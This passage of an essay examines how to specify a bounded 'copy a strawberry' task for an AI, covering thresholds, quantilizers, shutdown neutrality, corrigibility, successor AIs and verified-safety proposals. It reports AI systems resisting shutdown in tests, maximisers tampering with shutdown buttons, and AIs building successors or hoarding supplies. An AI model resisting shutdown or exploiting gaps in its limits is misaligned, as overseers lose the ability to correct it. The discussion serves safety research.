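An AI that has stopped can't release anything new, so the site would be easier to guard once the strawberries were complete. But "then stop" can mean at least four things, and each suggests a different physical test.

| What "stop" may mean | Candidate test |
|---|---|
| the goal gives no reason for more effort | some plan within a fixed budget of time and energy meets the goal as fully as any plan could |
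| the AI's computation ends | the AI's processors draw no power after the deadline |
| nothing the AI built goes on acting | no device that the AI made or altered is still working after the deadline |
| the AI leaves the world to run as it would | the AI sends no commands after the deadline |

An AI that lights a long fuse and then shuts down passes the tests for power and commands, but the fuse is still burning.

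### A goal that the AI can finish

A *task goal* is one that an AI can meet as fully as possible in a bounded space and time with bounded effort, so it gives no reason for endless effort. "Make as many strawberries as possible" is not a task goal, because more effort always produces more strawberries.

Other goals only look like tasks. Suppose the sorcerer's apprentice tells a broom to have the cauldron full by one o'clock, and the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full then and 0 if it isn't. This looks like a task because the cauldron is small, the deadline is near, and one full cauldron earns the highest possible score.

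The broom still floods the house if it maximises its expected score, which here is its estimate of the probability that the cauldron is full. Its eyes may be faulty or its memory of the last bucket wrong, so the estimate never reaches exactly 1, and another bucket always raises it slightly. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the general point that if every plan has a better alternative that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule), an AI that always prefers the better plan will use all the energy it can get.

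The same happens with strawberries. Suppose an AI's growing method produces a matching pair 60 percent of the time. Its scanner passes every matching pair but also one in a thousand of the others, and the AI regrows any pair that fails. The chance that a pair matches after passing one scan is

*0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.001)*

or 99.93 percent. A second scanner with independent faults raises this to 99.99993 percent. An AI that maximises its chance of success will then build a third scanner, and after that it will guard the plate against thieves and earthquakes.

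A threshold ends this series. The broom's rule could be to carry out a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of making the cauldron at least 90 percent full. For the strawberry task, the rule could require at least a 95 percent chance that a pair within the mismatch limit is on the plate at noon on day 365. One scan is enough, and further effort would not meet the rule any better.

A penalty for effort would also end the series. If each scan carried a penalty of a millionth of the value of success, the AI would stop after two, because a third would raise its chance of success by less than one in a million. But a meter on the AI's own equipment would not record a helper's effort, so a helper could do the third scan without penalty.

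The 95 percent in the rule is the AI's own estimate, so an overconfident AI could satisfy the rule with a bad plan. Operators can check for overconfidence by giving the AI many easier jobs first. If it gives each of 1,000 plans a 95 percent chance of success, about 950 should succeed. People choose the figures, but neither the rule nor this check requires any facts about what people want.

### What the threshold still permits

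The rule accepts every plan above 95 percent and does not rank them, so it allows both growing and scanning one pair and covering a continent with strawberry laboratories. It would also allow the broom to fill the cauldron by flooding the whole workshop.

The rule also doesn't cover what happens after the deadline. If the AI's equipment explodes at one minute past noon, the rule is still satisfied, because the strawberries were on the plate at noon. The AI therefore has no reason to cause or prevent such an explosion.

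A threshold on the main goal may not apply to every part of the AI. A routine that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible has no natural end, and it could keep requesting more computers after the strawberries were finished. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore asks for an AI that tries to do only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization". This is hard because becoming more capable helps with almost any job, so designers would have to remove the incentive to do so in many places.

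The AI could even replace itself with a maximiser, since a maximiser would very probably produce the strawberries and so the plan would pass the threshold. Arbital describes an AI with this kind of rule as consistent but not stable, because it approves of other ways of choosing plans as well as its own. This matters even if the AI never rewrites its whole program, since at many steps in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking any good one.

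### Optimising mildly

The threshold does not guarantee *mild optimisation*. A mildly optimising AI asked to paint one car pink paints it and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. This differs from having a low impact, because an AI with an impact penalty might try as hard as it could to reduce the penalty to zero. If the impact measure had even a subtle flaw, the AI would be likely to find it.

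Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a partial solution called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe, which is a list of plans with a probability for each. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* instead of taking the best.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives an exact formula, as that 2022 paper needs no arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Let *P(x)* be the probability of plan *x* in the base distribution and *u(x)* its score, and let *M* be the score that marks off the top fraction *q*. The quantilizer then chooses *x* with probability

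*Q(x) = P(x)/q* if *u(x) > M*, and *Q(x) = 0* if *u(x) < M*

Plans that score exactly *M* divide the remaining probability in proportion to *P(x)*. No plan can therefore become more than *1/q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If *c(x)* is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

*E_Q[c] = Σₓ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σₓ P(x)c(x) = E_P[c]/q*

For example, if one plan in a million causes a disaster and *q* is 1 percent, the quantilizer causes a disaster with a probability of at most one in 10,000. A maximiser would certainly cause one if the disastrous plan had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

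The guarantee is attractive for a human-blind AI because *c* can be any harm people care about, and the AI doesn't have to know what it is. People only have to know that plans from the base distribution rarely cause it.

Plans drawn from a base distribution of ordinary plans almost never produce matching strawberries. Suppose the distribution includes everything that laboratory technicians might do in a year, and that one plan in a billion succeeds. For the quantilizer to succeed 95 percent of the time, *q* has to be about one in a billion. The guarantee then allows a disastrous plan to become about a billion times as likely, which is no protection if disasters have a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. The bound also weakens if the AI chooses in stages. With ten stages and a *q* of 1 percent at each, a sequence of choices can become 10²⁰ times as likely.

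*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, which is especially hard to answer for a human-blind AI. Imitating technicians would require some model of how people behave. Sending random commands to robots would not, but it would hardly ever produce a strawberry. If people write the distribution themselves, the AI can use it without modeling people, but whether its plans are safe enough depends on the distribution's coverage.

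Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they would restrict all of an AI's planning and so reduce its performance too much. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an AI is rewarded for planning during training. For the strawberry task, a limit that made the AI's work slow or wasteful would be tolerable, but not one that prevented it from inventing the biotechnology.

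### Whether a trained mind would stop

Thresholds and quantilizers work only if builders can give an AI the rule they have written. A commenter on Soares's essay doubts that training could produce a sophisticated mind that wants to do a single task and would then "stop on a dime". In the commenter's view, training first produces simple habits, such as turning towards a maze's exit, and these grow into planning by a mind that keeps steering towards certain kinds of futures. An AI that had bred one puppy would use the same thinking to find a way to breed another, and it would realise that it had to preserve itself to do so.

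The commenter also thinks it would be very hard to raise a person who valued copying a strawberry and little else, and believes that trained AIs acquire values in much the same way as people do. When another participant asked why there would be no solution, the commenter replied that there might be no *reasonable* one, because the strawberry task might be harder than the work people need from an AI.

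A defender of the task answered that it resembles the uses of AI they find most promising, which are single, decisive interventions to reduce the danger from AI. If that is right, an AI that cannot stop after making two strawberries would also be a problem for those plans. The reply supports using the task as a test, but it doesn't show that an AI could pass.

Language models learn to stop in the limited sense of ending an answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a model ends its answer by producing a special marker, so the answer's length depends on what the model has learned. One training method gives no reward for answers above a certain length and lowers that limit over time. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards correct answers more when the reasoning is shorter. These results show that training can teach a model when it has reasoned enough,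 but a model that ends an answer may continue the same project in the next one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) criticises a 2023 mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar for expecting trained systems to avoid shutdown. The argument assumes that training fixes an AI's behaviour in the situations it has met, and that every goal consistent with this behaviour is equally likely. In a new situation, the AI can shut down or move on to states it can keep returning to. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of one of those other states produces a new goal that fits the training equally well. The new goal doesn't favour shutdown if the AI gives enough weight to the distant future. The probability that the AI shuts down is therefore at most one half, and it falls as more such states become available.

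Thorstad objects to the assumption that training implies nothing about new situations. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and leading AI systems also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This is a good objection to treating all the goals as equally likely. It is weaker for a human-blind AI, because it can't draw on everything people have written about obeying requests and would need many examples of shutdown in its own training. Soares expects even that training to fail if the AI's abilities suddenly improve.

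### Switching off the computer

Operators can end an AI's computation by cutting the power, even if the AI has not learned to stop. A meter can confirm that the processors have stopped, and this test requires no facts about anyone's wishes. But an AI with a reason to continue also has a reason to prevent the power cut.

Giving the AI the opposite preference is easy but not very useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an agent that gets negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it gets zero reward and can't leave. Such an agent shuts down as soon as possible, so it never copies the strawberry.

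In 2015, Soares and colleagues asked instead for corrigibility. In their account, a corrigible AI must accept correction and shutdown, tend to repair broken safety measures, preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops, and not deceive its programmers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed a narrower standard: the AI shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

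Thornley proved that these requirements conflict under some familiar assumptions about rational choice. A less familiar assumption is that the AI cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not the tampering itself. Such an AI will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutting down.

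Suppose the strawberries have a 99 percent chance of matching if operators shut the AI down now, and a 99.9 percent chance if it keeps checking for a month. The shutdown button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed if the AI leaves it alone, 10 percent if the AI tries to prevent this, and 90 percent if the AI tries to press it.

| What the AI does | Chance of shutdown | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
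| prevents the pressing | 10% | 99.81% |
| leaves the button alone | 50% | 99.45% |
| tries to press it | 90% | 99.09% |

A maximiser interferes with the shutdown button to gain about a third of a percentage point. An AI with a 95 percent threshold has no reason to interfere, because all three options meet the threshold. But this holds only once the strawberry is nearly finished. Earlier, a shutdown would leave the AI far below its threshold, and interfering might be the only option that meets it.

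Thornley's way out is to train an AI that has no preference between runs of different lengths. It can prefer one year-long run to another, but not a year-long run to a month-long one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents that collect coins in gridworlds and can press a button to delay their own shutdown. They used a reward that discourages an agent from always choosing the same length of run, and measured the agent's neutrality as

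*−Σₗ P(L = l) log₂ P(L = l)*

Here *L* is the length of the run. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Cullen and colleagues also measured usefulness, the number of coins an agent collects compared with the most it could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent usually presses it to get time to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it about half the time, and would do so even if the longer game contained a thousand more coins. This indifference is acceptable in the strawberry task, since operators can restart the AI if it stops before the fruit is ripe. But a neutral agent still delays its shutdown in about half of its runs, so the training removes its preference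 for long runs without making it stop.

Thorstad thinks this sacrifice may be unnecessary, because an AI's preferences can change when someone asks it to stop. For example, his dog wants to eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing may lead to disaster, and an AI that cares about people would take this into account. A human-blind AI can infer much less from such a request, because it has no detailed idea of why someone would make one. It needs a solution like Thornley's, which treats the shutdown button as part of the physical world.

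Tests of language models suggest that unclear instructions cause some of their resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when a stronger instruction also explained that they should keep asking for the next problem in order to shut down.

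Those models are now well behind the best available. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more flexible test, which inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for the operator's digital signature to be checked. Treating postponement as a separate answer suits the strawberry task, where an AI may need time to close a container before it stops.

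### Helpers, successors and a refrigerator

Cutting the AI's power doesn't stop the machines it has built. The AI might leave behind a robot that guards the plate, equipment that preserves it, a second AI that continues the research, or a refrigerator that keeps the strawberries fresh. A deadline removes one reason to build such devices, because the strawberries and the plate have to be in the right condition only at noon on the last day.

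The most worrying thing the AI could leave behind is a second AI. Arbital points out that building one could count as a lazy solution, since even a person may prefer to build a machine to do the work. A specification for mild optimisation therefore has to include the efforts of any successor. It could allow a successor that optimises just as mildly, but not a maximiser.

One could instead forbid machines on the site from using energy after the deadline. An electricity meter would detect the refrigerator but miss a battery, a wound spring or a fungus living on sugar. A ban on all energy use would rule out the strawberries themselves, because their cells keep respiring after harvest. Even that ban would allow a fortress, since its walls need no power to keep people out.

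The specification has to distinguish things that continue the AI's work from things that merely result from it. Causation alone is too broad a test, because the AI's actions affect the weather and so, eventually, almost everything.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more selective test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so the mouse has a 70 percent chance of finding it by choosing right and a 30 percent chance by choosing left. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse learned of the change, it would go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

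Whether the refrigerator passes the test depends on whether we include the AI that designed it. Suppose someone rewires the cooling unit so that it heats. The thermostat would keep working the same way and cook the strawberries, so by itself it is not an agent. But if the AI had known about the wiring when it designed the refrigerator, it would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of a thermostat and the process that created it as an agent.

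Both versions of the test cause trouble for a ban on leaving agents behind. If the test excludes how a device came about, it doesn't count the refrigerator as an agent, and it probably doesn't count a robot guard controlled by a trained network that no longer learns. Kenton and colleagues say that such a fixed network is generally not an agent by itself. If the test includes the creation process, it counts the guard, but also the refrigerator and even a rock that the AI chose to fit a particular pipe.

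The second version defines "set up by the AI". A device is set up to have some effect if the AI would have built or placed it differently had it known that the effect would be different. Operators could test this without knowing what anyone wants, by rerunning the AI in a simulation with changed facts about cooling units or pipes. Rerunning software is much easier than rerunning a human engineer's decisions.

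The strawberries meet this definition too, because the AI would have put them elsewhere if the plate had been elsewhere. The specification therefore needs a list of permitted leftovers, including the fruit and the plate. The people who write the list have to decide whether to allow the refrigerator, but a machine can then apply the list.

The results also depend on which variables the operators put in the model. Kenton and colleagues show that when a model leaves out the variable that represents a decision, their method can label that variable's effects as decisions instead. A helper that nobody thought to include could go unnoticed. Each variable needs a clear procedure for measuring and changing it, which is hard to provide for everything in a stadium.

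The definition also leaves out accidents. If an engineered microbe escapes from a waste tank, and the AI would have built the same tank whatever the microbe did, then the AI did not set the microbe up to do anything, even though the microbe can multiply for years. Under this definition, "nothing it set up goes on acting" can be a causal criterion that doesn't refer to wishes, but it covers only effects that influenced what the AI did. The limits on what leaves the site have to deal with accidents.

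### Leaving the world alone

In the simplest sense, an AI that sends no more commands leaves the world to run as it otherwise would. Operators can check this from a log of its outputs. A stricter reading would require the world to return to the course it would have taken if the AI had never acted. But achieving that might require the AI to keep working long after it finished the strawberries, so this reading conflicts with the other meanings of "stop".

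The commenter who doubted that trained minds would stop also argued that an AI with good values would refuse to stand idle. About 1.8 people die every second, or about 57 million during a year-long strawberry task. A capable AI that cared about human life would want to help them, and it would also worry about dangerous AIs that other people might build, so its good values would make it fail the task.

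This objection has little force for a human-blind AI, which has no detailed idea of what death means to people and no wish to prevent it. An AI that cared about people could also stand by if it gave enough weight to its operators' instructions. The objection still shows that passing the test is not evidence of good values.

An AI can also do harm by sending no commands. If it has been running the ventilation that keeps engineered spores inside the site, the fans may stop when it does, letting the spores escape. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests counting a shutdown state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly.

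The content of the word "harmlessly" depends on facts about what people care about, so a human-blind AI can't apply it without those facts. Its operators can replace the word with a handover list of which fans stay on, which valves close and who controls them afterwards. The AI can follow the list without knowing what people care about, but if its new biotechnology needs a kind of containment that nobody foresaw, the list won't include it.

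## What a formal task leaves for people to decide

The full strawberry instruction includes a formula for matching cells, limits on what crosses the stadium walls, a deadline, a threshold for success and a handover list. A human-blind AI could apply each clause without knowing what anyone wants. But people chose the clauses hoping that together they would rule out every serious harm, and the AI can't notice if they don't. The plan of giving such an AI a purely formal task therefore depends on how much harm the omissions could cause and whether people can find them first.

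### A theorem that nobody has stated

In March 2022, Yudkowsky and others answered readers' questions about *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of published debates on AI risk. An anonymous questioner asked why people couldn't leave part of the alignment problem to a machine that searches for proofs. Researchers would write down a property that a safe optimiser should have, such as never creating other optimisers that work against its objective. The machine would look for a program and a proof that the program has that property.

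The questioner suggested that this might fail because people can't state the property as a theorem, because a proof wouldn't help much, or because the search is itself dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the trouble was almost entirely in stating the theorem. He asked how anyone would state one about an AI that puts two cellularly identical strawberries on a plate, and invents all the technology for it, without destroying the world. He wrote that anyone who could do so would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI" (an artificial general intelligence). The figure is above 100 percent presumably because builders might get an AI to behave well without being able to write down in full what good behavior is.

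The questioner replied that the proposal had been more modest. A proven optimiser would certainly put the strawberries on the plate and almost certainly destroy the world in the process. That would still be progress, because engineers don't know how to reliably give an AI even a silly goal. A goal that also ruled out the destruction would be much harder to express.

The reply separates two parts of the theorem. Let *π* be the AI's plan, *G* the event that a matching pair is on the plate at the deadline, and *L₁* to *Lₙ* the limits in the document. The theorem would then say

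*P(G and L₁ and … and Lₙ | π) ≥ 0.95*

The formula for matching cells supplies most of *G*. The listed limits have to cover "without destroying the world", and how well they do so depends on what their writers foresee. Calculating the probability *P* is also difficult, because it requires a model that can predict the effects of technology nobody has invented.

Soares made a related point in the same thread. Argmax, a function that picks the best action given a full description of what each action leads to, already exists on paper, but having it doesn't help anyone. The questioner accepted that much of the work is connecting actions to the value of their results.

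### Wishes and their patches

An older thought experiment shows how a list of limits can go wrong. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It has scanners and can match patterns, but it doesn't understand language. Its owner wants to get his mother out of a burning building. He identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

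The owner entered only physical terms, namely a shape, a point and a distance. He could add a rule against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. To write each rule, he has to imagine one course of events, see that she would die, and rule it out. With enough rules, the wish becomes a table of his judgements on everything that could happen. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

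A commenter objects that the disaster depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose firefighters have a one in 100 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her out. If the pump accepts any future in which she is outside, the firefighters are still 10,000 times as likely as the explosion to get her out. This is a good objection for rescues, which happen every day. It helps much less with strawberries because ordinary plans almost never produce a matching pair, which is also why a quantilizer helps less there.

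In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note because people were citing the essay as a claim that AI could not understand human values. He says it is about how much information a goal has to contain, regardless of what an AI can predict. A language model would know that the owner wants his mother alive, but it might not act on that knowledge. A human-blind AI would not have that knowledge.

Even if no wish smaller than human morality is safe to give the pump, the strawberry task may not be hopeless, because an AI could have the corrigibility that the pump lacks. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, but it is set to avoid any future in which someone presses that button. In the story, a burning beam crushes the owner as he reaches for it. An AI that let its operators interrupt it would give them a chance to fix a bad list, provided they noticed the damage while it was still small.

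### Turning judgements into numbers

Defenders of a formal task can answer that people do this kind of valuing in advance all the time. A regulator who sets a limit on radiation weighs the risk of cancer against the benefits of X-rays and power stations. Afterwards, a technician needs only the number and a meter. A human-blind AI has a crude model of people as warm, breakable objects, and a specification could protect those objects without mentioning their minds. For everywhere outside the stadium, it might include these limits:

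- *Air:* oxygen stays between 19.5 and 23.5 percent wherever there are people.
- *Temperature:* the AI's work changes no place's daily average by more than 0.1 degrees.
- *Radiation:* the AI's work adds at most 1 millisievert a year to anyone's dose.
- *Force:* nothing that the AI makes or moves strikes a human body.
- *Poisons:* the AI's work pushes no substance on a published list above its safe concentration.

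Regulators already use the figures for oxygen and radiation. Together the five limits rule out many of the ways an AI could kill everyone quickly, and they depend on people's minds only because people choose them. For example, people choose to limit air pollution because they want clean air, but the pollution can be measured without referring to what anyone wants. This is a serious point in favour of the plan.

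Now suppose the AI can order supplies before the door closes. More spare parts make success slightly more likely, so it orders most of the world's sterile tubing and filters. Hospitals run short, and patients who need dialysis start to die within a week or two. The air, temperature and radiation are all normal, and the AI hasn't struck or poisoned anyone.

A cap on purchases would close this gap. To cover deaths that nobody thought of, a broader rule could require that the AI's work not reduce the expected number of beating human hearts by more than a tiny amount. Whether a heart is beating is a physical fact, and the rule would also apply to the escaped microbe that kills only wheat.

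But an AI has to apply this rule before it acts, when it can only forecast deaths. Whether patients die of a shortage depends on whether hospital managers find other suppliers, factories add shifts and governments ration what is left. These responses depend on what people want and how they act on it. So a rule about heartbeats has dependence of content when the AI uses it to choose a plan, even though anyone could check the result afterwards with a stethoscope.

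The AI could instead assume the worst, that nobody adapts to a shortage, and refuse to buy almost anything scarce. This would severely limit it in most jobs, but might only cause a long delay in making strawberries that nobody urgently needs. The rule would still permit plans that left people blind or unconscious, as long as their hearts kept beating, so the writers would have to add limits for those cases too.

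### Whether a safe AI can do without human values

Stuart Armstrong used the strawberry task to argue that no such list is enough. He favours aiming at human values from the start, because an AI needs them to be safe. He contrasts this with first learning to make a powerful AI do any task safely and adding human values later.

Armstrong grants that an AI confined to a box might make the strawberries with the materials at hand, but his argument is about an AI that acts outside one. If that AI builds swarms of tiny machines to gather resources, it has to decide whether anyone may use them once the strawberries are finished, and who. People can settle this in advance by requiring in the handover list that the AI destroy the machines, but only if they foresee that it might build them.

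He also expects the AI to run into what he calls model splintering, in which it becomes unclear how a concept applies in a new situation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of an AI that can recognise a hot dog and then sees an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. The concepts in a frozen list can splinter too. "Human body" is clear enough on a street, but a laboratory with new biotechnology might produce human tissue that lives and responds to injury without belonging to any person, and the AI would have to guess whether the limits protected that tissue.

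Rohin Shah replied that he agreed with Armstrong's premise but found the conclusion weak. He accepted that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, so a safe AI must know something about them, but perhaps no more than a well-meaning assistant knows about an employer. Such an assistant explains the options and asks the employer before making a choice with big consequences. Another commenter suggested that the AI should carry out a plan only if it hardly resembles causing destruction or doing something the supervisor would dislike, and should otherwise do nothing.

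These replies work well against the claim that a safe AI needs all of human morality. They don't help a human-blind AI, because both require the AI to have a decent idea of what its supervisor would mind. Shah thought it would take great effort to keep such knowledge out of an AI, and said that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might already know more about human values than he did.

Another comment in that discussion is that an AI searching for any plan that passes a handwritten list of criteria will tend to find plans that violate the unwritten ones. Suppose there are a million possible plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the list catches 999 of those. An AI that picks at random from the plans that pass has about a one in a million chance of doing harm. An AI that picks the plan that takes the least effort will certainly do harm if the remaining harmful plan takes the least effort because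 it skips a precaution. So a list can work well for checking plans that come from another source but fail badly when it is the only guide to finding them.

### Watching the AI instead of perfecting the list

Operators don't have to rely on the document alone if they can also see what the AI is thinking about. Scott Garrabrant gave this as his main reason for avoiding human models when he debated the subject with Shah in 2021, two years after he and Ramana Kumar published *Thoughts on Human Models*. He thought that, with enough research, overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. He had no such hope of telling whether an AI is modeling people to help them or to manipulate them, so a ban on all thoughts about people would be much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative ones.

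Shah thought the amount an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task. Garrabrant pointed out that it also depends on how people train the AI. If they grade its reasoning as well as its answers, the grades carry information about the graders. Shah agreed and, using admittedly invented numbers, suggested that such grading might multiply what a physics AI learns about people by ten but increase what a sales AI learns by only 1 percent.

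Grading only the results avoids the leak, and the strawberry task allows it because instruments can compare the cells. But then the AI has to discover, by something like evolution, how to reason, and Garrabrant conceded that its methods might be alien and hard to understand. The two men agreed that the leak and the alien methods were different kinds of risk. For the strawberry document, grading only the results seems more dangerous wherever the list of limits has gaps, because nobody would correct methods that exploit them.

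Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed about how far the approach could go. Shah expected an AI limited to science to be the safer kind while it was only somewhat more capable than people, but thought a vastly more capable one might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, learn about people very quickly and turn against them. Garrabrant answered that he didn't want to use such systems forever, because human values have to shape the future at some point. Shah still thought methods using human feedback were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

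Vanessa Kosoy, an AI theorist, argued in her comment on Soares's essay for having the AI learn its user's preferences. Her proposal uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alex Appel and explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The theory is meant to define formally which programs are running in the universe. A user is one such program. The AI would identify the right one through a kind of handshake, then work out the user's preferences only from behaviour before the AI existed, so it could gain nothing by changing the user's mind.

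Kosoy's instruction would be as formal as the strawberry document but would list no limits. It would refer to a person and leave the AI to find out what that person values. A fully formal task can therefore still have dependence of content, which in her case is deliberate. Her proposal has open problems, including how to stop the AI from believing that a powerful creator is simulating its world. It also wouldn't work for a human-blind AI, which can't study the person the instruction refers to.

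### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches to AI safety with three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, which might be a proof that the AI always complies or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

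The stadium's limits would make a natural safety specification. The world model wouldn't have to describe everything, but it should include every future effect that bears on the limits and overestimate those effects where it can't be exact. It could assume, for example, that any engineered cell that gets outside survives and multiplies.

Much depends on what the modellers take for granted. With three good filters in a row that fail independently, the chance that any of 10,000 engineered cells escapes is below one in a million. But suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the builders fitted all three filters with the same faulty seal, which lets cells past. The true risk is then about one in a thousand, and a fourth filter with the same seal would hardly reduce it. In general,

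*P(harm) ≤ δ + m + c*

where *δ* is the verifier's bound on breaking the limits, *m* is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and *c* is the chance of a harm that breaks none of the limits. More computing power for the verifier can shrink *δ*. It does nothing about *m* or *c*, and *c* is dependence of coverage written as a probability.

A human-blind AI's world model can't predict people, so a cautious modeller would allow them to do anything physically possible. No guarantee could then hold, because somebody could cut a hole in the stadium wall the next morning. The operators have to add assumptions, such as "nobody breaches the wall", and the proof covers only cases where these are true. Such assumptions are reasonable for a small crew with a written procedure, but much less so for hospital managers and factories all over the world. The approach therefore suits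 a sealed site far better than an AI that trades with the outside.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design among its priorities, but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. Research on the idea has not yet produced anything close to a verified biology laboratory. The paper also includes research on turning part of what an AI has learned into formally verified code. For example, a physicist who has discovered a way to steer a rocket could usually program it, but could not program the way they recognise a parent's face. Keeping a growth chamber at a fixed temperature is like steering the rocket, while recognising a diseased patch of fruit at a glance may be more like recognising the face.

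*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) still presents world models that are both learned and formally checkable as a vision for the next generation of agents. It cites encouraging progress on parts of this, including learned models with measurable error and training methods that guarantee a safe improvement in an agent's behaviour. An AI copying a strawberry would need all of this for chemistry and biology that it had only just invented.

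### Why mathematics is easier

Proof search has become far more powerful since the anonymous questioner proposed it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

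The theorem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. VP ≠ VNP implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Proving this took decades, but it can be stated with a few definitions, none of which refers to anything outside mathematics.

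Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can't verify whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive" when formalizing it, an AI can refute that version at once with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will accept the refutation. The author can then see the mistake, add the missing condition and try again.

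A missing word in the strawberry document could also make the task much easier than its writers intended, but the easy solution would happen in the physical world, and correcting the document would not take back a released microbe. Simulations let people make some of these mistakes without real-world consequences, but only those that the simulation represents. The progress of 2026 therefore supports Yudkowsky's answer to the questioner. Machines can now find proofs that people had sought for decades, but nobody has yet stated the strawberry task as a theorem for them to prove.

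### Letting another AI write the list

An AI that knows a lot about people could help write a formal task. It could draft the limits, look for plans that satisfy them and still cause harm, and suggest patches. The human-blind AI would have no contact with this drafter and would receive only the finished document, which people could study for as long as they liked. That is safer than letting the drafter answer questions during the work.

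The most capable drafters available learned from human text, so Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits also applies to the document. A drafter that has learned what reassures its readers may produce a list that only looks complete. People could partly protect themselves by comparing lists from several drafters.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake that could help here. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 40 gaps in the document and another team, working separately, finds 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total is

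*40 × 30 / 24 = 50*

The teams have found 46 different gaps, so an estimated total of 50 leaves about four. But the method assumes that all gaps are about equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Two AI systems trained on much the same text are likely to overlook the same things. If there were another 20 gaps that neither could find, the estimate would still be 50.

A better list also gives the human-blind AI more information about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. The oxygen limits reveal that the protected objects breathe, and limits on noise and glare would reveal the range of their hearing and sight. A clause against blocking people's view of the sea would reveal something about their tastes. The writers can minimize such clues by using broad limits, such as a flat ceiling on everything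 that leaves the site, but these limits also get in the way of useful work.

### What success would be good for

Kumar and Garrabrant ask how people would get a good future out of an AI that had mastered a task with no human content, such as proving theorems or building objects atom by atom. Giving access to everyone, or to only a few people, would not obviously lead to a world that realises their values, and someone would still have to decide what to build.

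One participant in the 2022 discussion said that Yudkowsky means the strawberry example quite literally as a measure of ability. On this account, an AI that can copy the strawberry is roughly capable enough for the decisive interventions the task's defenders have in mind. But such an intervention has to affect the world outside the stadium, and probably what people do there, so the people specifying it could not rely on a wall to make up for gaps in their list.

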